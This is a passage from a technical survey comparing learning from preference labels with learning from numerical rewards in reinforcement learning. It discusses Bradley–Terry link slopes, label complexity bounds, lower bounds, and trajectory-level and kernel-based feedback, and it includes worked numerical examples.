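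Wang, Hong and Wang note that their argument extends from finite classes to infinite ones through covering numbers. For the bilinear model, log N would then be of order d²·log T, and their general-preference bound would be of order η·e^(3η)·d²·(log T)², which depends on neither κ nor C. If we ignore constants, this is smaller than the logarithmic bound of Lee and colleagues for η below about 2.8, with ten features, κ = 5 and the best possible coverage.

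## Is learning from preferences harder than learning from rewards?

"Harder" could mean a larger eluder dimension, more episodes in the environment, more work for labelers, or more regret. Learning from preferences instead of rewards can greatly increase one of these while leaving another unchanged.

The eluder dimension can be larger for preferences than for rewards. In the class with one free constant per prompt, about 20 well-chosen noiseless ratings identify one of a million candidate reward functions, whereas a comparison between two answers to the same prompt tests only one candidate. But choosing a wrong candidate in that class rarely reduces the reward, so a larger dimension does not by itself mean a larger loss.

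### What is one label worth?

Fisher information lets us compare ratings with preference labels. A direct observation of a reward gap, with noise of variance 1, carries information 1 about the gap. If the learner instead rates the two items separately, each with variance 1, the difference between the ratings has variance 2 and carries information 1/2. A Bradley–Terry label carries information σ′(z), where z is the gap.

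| Reward gap | Labels equal to one observation of the gap | Labels equal to two separate ratings | Information left after hiding the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 150 | 75 | 2% |
| 10 | 22,028 | 11,014 | 0.014% |

The last column does not depend on the choice of unit variance. A Bradley–Terry judge acts as if it sees the gap plus logistic noise and reports only whether the sum is positive. The noisy gap itself would carry information 1/3, whatever the size of the true gap. Its sign keeps three quarters of that information when the items are equally good and almost none when they are very unequal.

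When two options have similar rewards, learning from comparisons is harder than learning from ratings by only a constant factor. When the gap is large, the added difficulty enters the proofs at the step that converts errors in probability into errors in reward. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) adapts the algorithm of Xie and colleagues to ratings by changing the loss used to fit the rewards. The paper notes that this removes a term from their bound that came from converting logistic loss into squared loss.

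### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Wang and colleagues show that learning from preferences need not take more episodes than learning from rewards. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that uses numerical rewards. The interface records one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. Let g be the largest reward error that the algorithm tolerates. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface takes these steps.

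1. If it has already given a reward for τ, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise it checks whether all remaining functions agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within g. If they do, it returns the value under any one of them and leaves the judge alone.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares τ with τ₀ m times. The interface returns the gap whose win probability is closest to the observed win rate.
4. It then discards every function whose squared errors on the gaps measured so far sum to more than g²/16.

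Every returned reward is too low by the same amount, r*(τ₀), so the best policy does not change. The algorithm therefore runs as many episodes as it would with slightly inaccurate numerical rewards. The judge can reuse the recording of τ₀, so the learner never has to run a bad policy again just to produce a trajectory for comparison.

The number of labels depends on d, the eluder dimension at scale g/2 of R with a free constant added. Suppose m is large enough to measure each gap to within g/(8√d). The true function's squared errors over d measurements then sum to at most g²/64, so it stays in the set. Whenever the remaining functions disagree by more than g about a new trajectory, at least one of them is wrong by more than g/2, although it nearly agrees with the truth on every trajectory measured before. The measured trajectories therefore form a sequence of surprises, and there are at most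 d of them. Reaching the required accuracy through a link with slope at least c takes m of order d/(c²g²), so the total number of labels is of order

d²/(c²g²) = κ²d²/g²,

up to logarithms. Raising the gap range from 1 to 5 multiplies this by about 870.

If the judge compares single steps whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is only 5.1. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Wang and colleagues find a policy within ε of the best from about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² labels. With 50 state–action pairs and five steps, that is roughly 260 labels per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

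Wang and colleagues say that the number of labels does not scale with the number of episodes, but whether this holds depends on g. Their general method for making any algorithm tolerate reward errors guarantees a tolerance of only g = 1/C for an algorithm that needs C episodes. The label bound then becomes κ²d²C², which grows with the square of the number of episodes. For general reward classes, d can itself grow like 1/g, as it does for the nearly flat functions, and the label bound then grows like 1/g⁴.

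The interface also needs independent answers to the same question. With d = 100, g = 0.1 and κ = 5.1, m is about 260,000 before constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings of K trajectories. The extension reduces the number of queries by a factor of up to K only if a person who ranks many copies of two items judges each pair of copies independently.

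Their second algorithm, P-OMLE, avoids repeated questions. It fits rewards directly to the labels by maximum likelihood and compares one new trajectory with τ₀ in each iteration. The reward part of its label bound is of order κ²H²d·log N/ε², where N is the number of reward functions. This is linear in the dimension, whereas combining the interface with the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm gives a cubic bound. However, P-OMLE collects new trajectories for every label, so κ² also appears in the bound on the number of episodes.

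### Could a local slope replace the worst one?

Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace c and reduce the exponential dependence on H. For their interface, a better concentration inequality would already remove one factor of κ. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the variance of the labels. A label's variance equals the slope σ′, so it is small when the outcome is nearly certain. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance and, combined with self-concordance, reduces m to order κd/g² and the total to order κd²/g².

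The remaining factor comes from the fixed opponent τ₀. If τ₀ is bad, the comparisons that matter stay on the flat part of the link, so using a local slope helps only if the learner also changes what it compares.

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) does this for kernel models. In each round, its algorithm compares the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain and then eliminates actions that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining actions become more alike in reward, so their comparisons move towards the steep part of the link. The regret is of order √(Γ(T)·T), where Γ(T), the maximum information gain, measures how much T observations can reveal about a function of the assumed smoothness.

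This is also the best known rate for numerical observations. Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of preference labels needed to find a nearly optimal action is of the same order as the number of ratings. This comparison covers only growth with T and ignores constants. Before the first elimination, the algorithm may still have to compare very unequal actions.

This and the localised bounds support the conjecture for bandits in which the learner chooses both items. When the learner must act in an unknown environment, recent general bounds still multiply the main regret term by a global inverse slope.

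### When no number of labels is enough

The interface assumes that the learner knows the link function and that the function's slope is never zero. For each assumption, Wang and colleagues give an example of why it shouldn't be dropped.

Suppose the link is unknown, an episode ends in one of three outcomes, s₁, s₂ or s₃, and the learner knows every preference probability exactly. The logistic link can explain these probabilities, but so can one that rises from 1/2 with slope 1 up to a reward gap of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 beyond that.

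| Comparison | Win probability | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ against s₂ | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| s₂ against s₃ | 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| s₁ against s₃ | 0.903 | 2.233 | 0.5 |

Set the reward of s₂ to 0. Action b always leads to s₂, while action a leads to s₁ or s₃ at random. The paper prints probabilities of 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃, which give action a an average reward of

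0.39 × 0.847 − 0.61 × 1.386 = −0.515 under the logistic link, and

0.39 × 0.2 − 0.61 × 0.3 = −0.105 under the other.

Action b is better in both cases, so the printed example fails. Swapping the two probabilities repairs it:

0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, and

0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005.

Now b is better under the logistic link and a is better under the other link, and more comparisons cannot show which is better. The ranking differs between the two links in this way for any probability of s₁ between 0.600 and 0.621.

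The example works only if actions can have random outcomes. If each action always led to the same outcome, the learner would only have to rank the outcomes, and every increasing link gives the same ranking. To choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, the learner must also know how large the gaps between the outcomes' rewards are.

Under a step-function link, preferences show only the order of the rewards. Suppose s₁ always beats s₂ and s₂ always beats s₃. Rewards of (0.5, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −0.5) are both consistent with these preferences. If action a now leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, its average reward is −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, while b still earns 0. Numerical ratings of the three outcomes would determine the better action in both examples.

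The difficulty disappears if the goal is to win comparisons. In the repaired example, a beats b with probability

0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505,

whatever the link. For judges whose preferences may contain cycles, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When the judge looks only at final states, they run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. The judge's choice gives a reward of 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each copy must therefore cope with rewards that change as the other copy learns. For S states and A actions, about S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many labels are enough. This bound contains no κ, but it also gives no guarantee about reward.

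### A lower bound from pass-or-fail feedback

Chen and colleagues derive their lower bound from reinforcement learning with once-per-episode feedback, where the learner finds out only whether each trajectory passed or failed. The results of two episodes yield one preference label, so any preference algorithm can also solve this problem. The algorithm's regret in pass probability is exactly twice its regret in win probability, because the link in this construction has slope 1/2.

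If d₁ features describe the environment and d₂ features describe the preferences, every algorithm has regret of at least order

(d₁ + d₂)√K

on some problem with K episodes. The term in d₁ comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, since replacing step rewards with their total cannot help the learner. The term in d₂ comes from linear bandits, with each trajectory treated as an action. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm achieves d₁√(HK) + d₂√K, up to logarithms. They conjecture that a finer analysis would remove the extra √H. For a linear link, then, preferences add nothing to the rate in d₂ and K.

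For general classes, the reduction can loosen the bound more. If G is the class of possible pass probabilities, the preference algorithm's bound depends on the dimension of the difference class of G, which can be far larger than the dimension of G. When Chen and colleagues apply a modified version of their algorithm directly to pass-or-fail results, its bound depends on the dimension of G.

### The cost of judging whole trajectories

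Unlike ordinary rewards, preference labels for trajectories compare two trajectories instead of measuring the reward of each, and they arrive only at the end of an episode. For trajectory comparisons, Wang and colleagues' interface requires an algorithm that can learn from one total reward per trajectory, and it guarantees only that learning from preferences takes no more episodes than that algorithm would.

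Learning from an episode's total reward can already be much harder than learning from step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps, known transitions and a reward that is a d-dimensional generalised linear function. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward after every step, but every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d when it sees only the total.

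In the setting that Chen, Jia and colleagues study, learning from comparisons is little harder than learning from total rewards. Their general algorithm for total rewards needs on the order of C·H³/ε² episodes, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the function classes. The coverability coefficient C measures how well a single distribution can cover the states and actions that all the policies visit. They prove an equivalent guarantee for Bradley–Terry preferences. But their total rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps κ at or below 5.1 for the standard logistic link, so the equivalence does not cover the saturation that appears at wide reward ranges.

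Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (2026), introduce a complexity measure for both features of trajectory preferences, the dual episodic eluder dimension. For linear MDPs, where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, it is of order dH. Their algorithm, RTPQ, then has regret of order

dH√T · max(H^1.5, 1/c),

up to logarithms. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards. Their bound does have the same √T growth, but the factor 1/c can still be exponential in H. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and c is the slope floor over all possible totals, 1/c exceeds e^H and is always the larger term in the maximum. At H = 10 it is about 22,000, compared with 32 for H^1.5. If the rewards are scaled so that totals never exceed 1 and the link stays the same, 1/c is at most 5.1, and H^1.5 is larger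 from H = 3 onwards.

Smooth nonlinear rewards and transitions make the rate itself worse. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) model both with kernels, which specify how similar a function's values should be at nearby inputs. In each round, their algorithm PROSTO runs two policies and receives a single label. It fits the rewards by logistic regression and learns the transitions separately. An exploration bonus for a whole trajectory would require knowing the trajectory in advance, so PROSTO instead adds a random function to the estimated rewards, with larger variation in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.

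The regret after K rounds is at most of order

κ · max(H^2.5 · K^(1 − (a−1)²/(2a(a+1))), H³ · K^(1 − (a−1)/(2(a+1)))),

up to logarithms. For the Matérn kernels, a standard family, a = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν measures smoothness and d is the number of input coordinates. The average regret always tends to zero, but slowly for rough functions. At a = 2, the first term grows like K^(11/12), so halving the average regret takes about 4,100 times as many rounds. For single-step comparisons with the same kernel, Kayal and colleagues' bound grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithms, and halving the average takes 16 times as many.

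Kernel MDPs are difficult even with a reward after every step, so comparisons do not fully explain this difference. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, only one earlier algorithm had sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels in that setting, and nobody has shown how to run it in polynomial time. It divides the state-action space into small regions and fits a simple model in each. The learner cannot use this approach with feedback on whole trajectories, because transitions are random and it cannot know beforehand which regions an episode will visit. It remains open whether another method can reach the optimal rate.

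The factor κ also increases the number of rounds needed before the bound becomes informative. With five steps, a = 2 and κ = 150, the bound falls below the largest possible loss of 5 per round only after more than 10³⁸ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.
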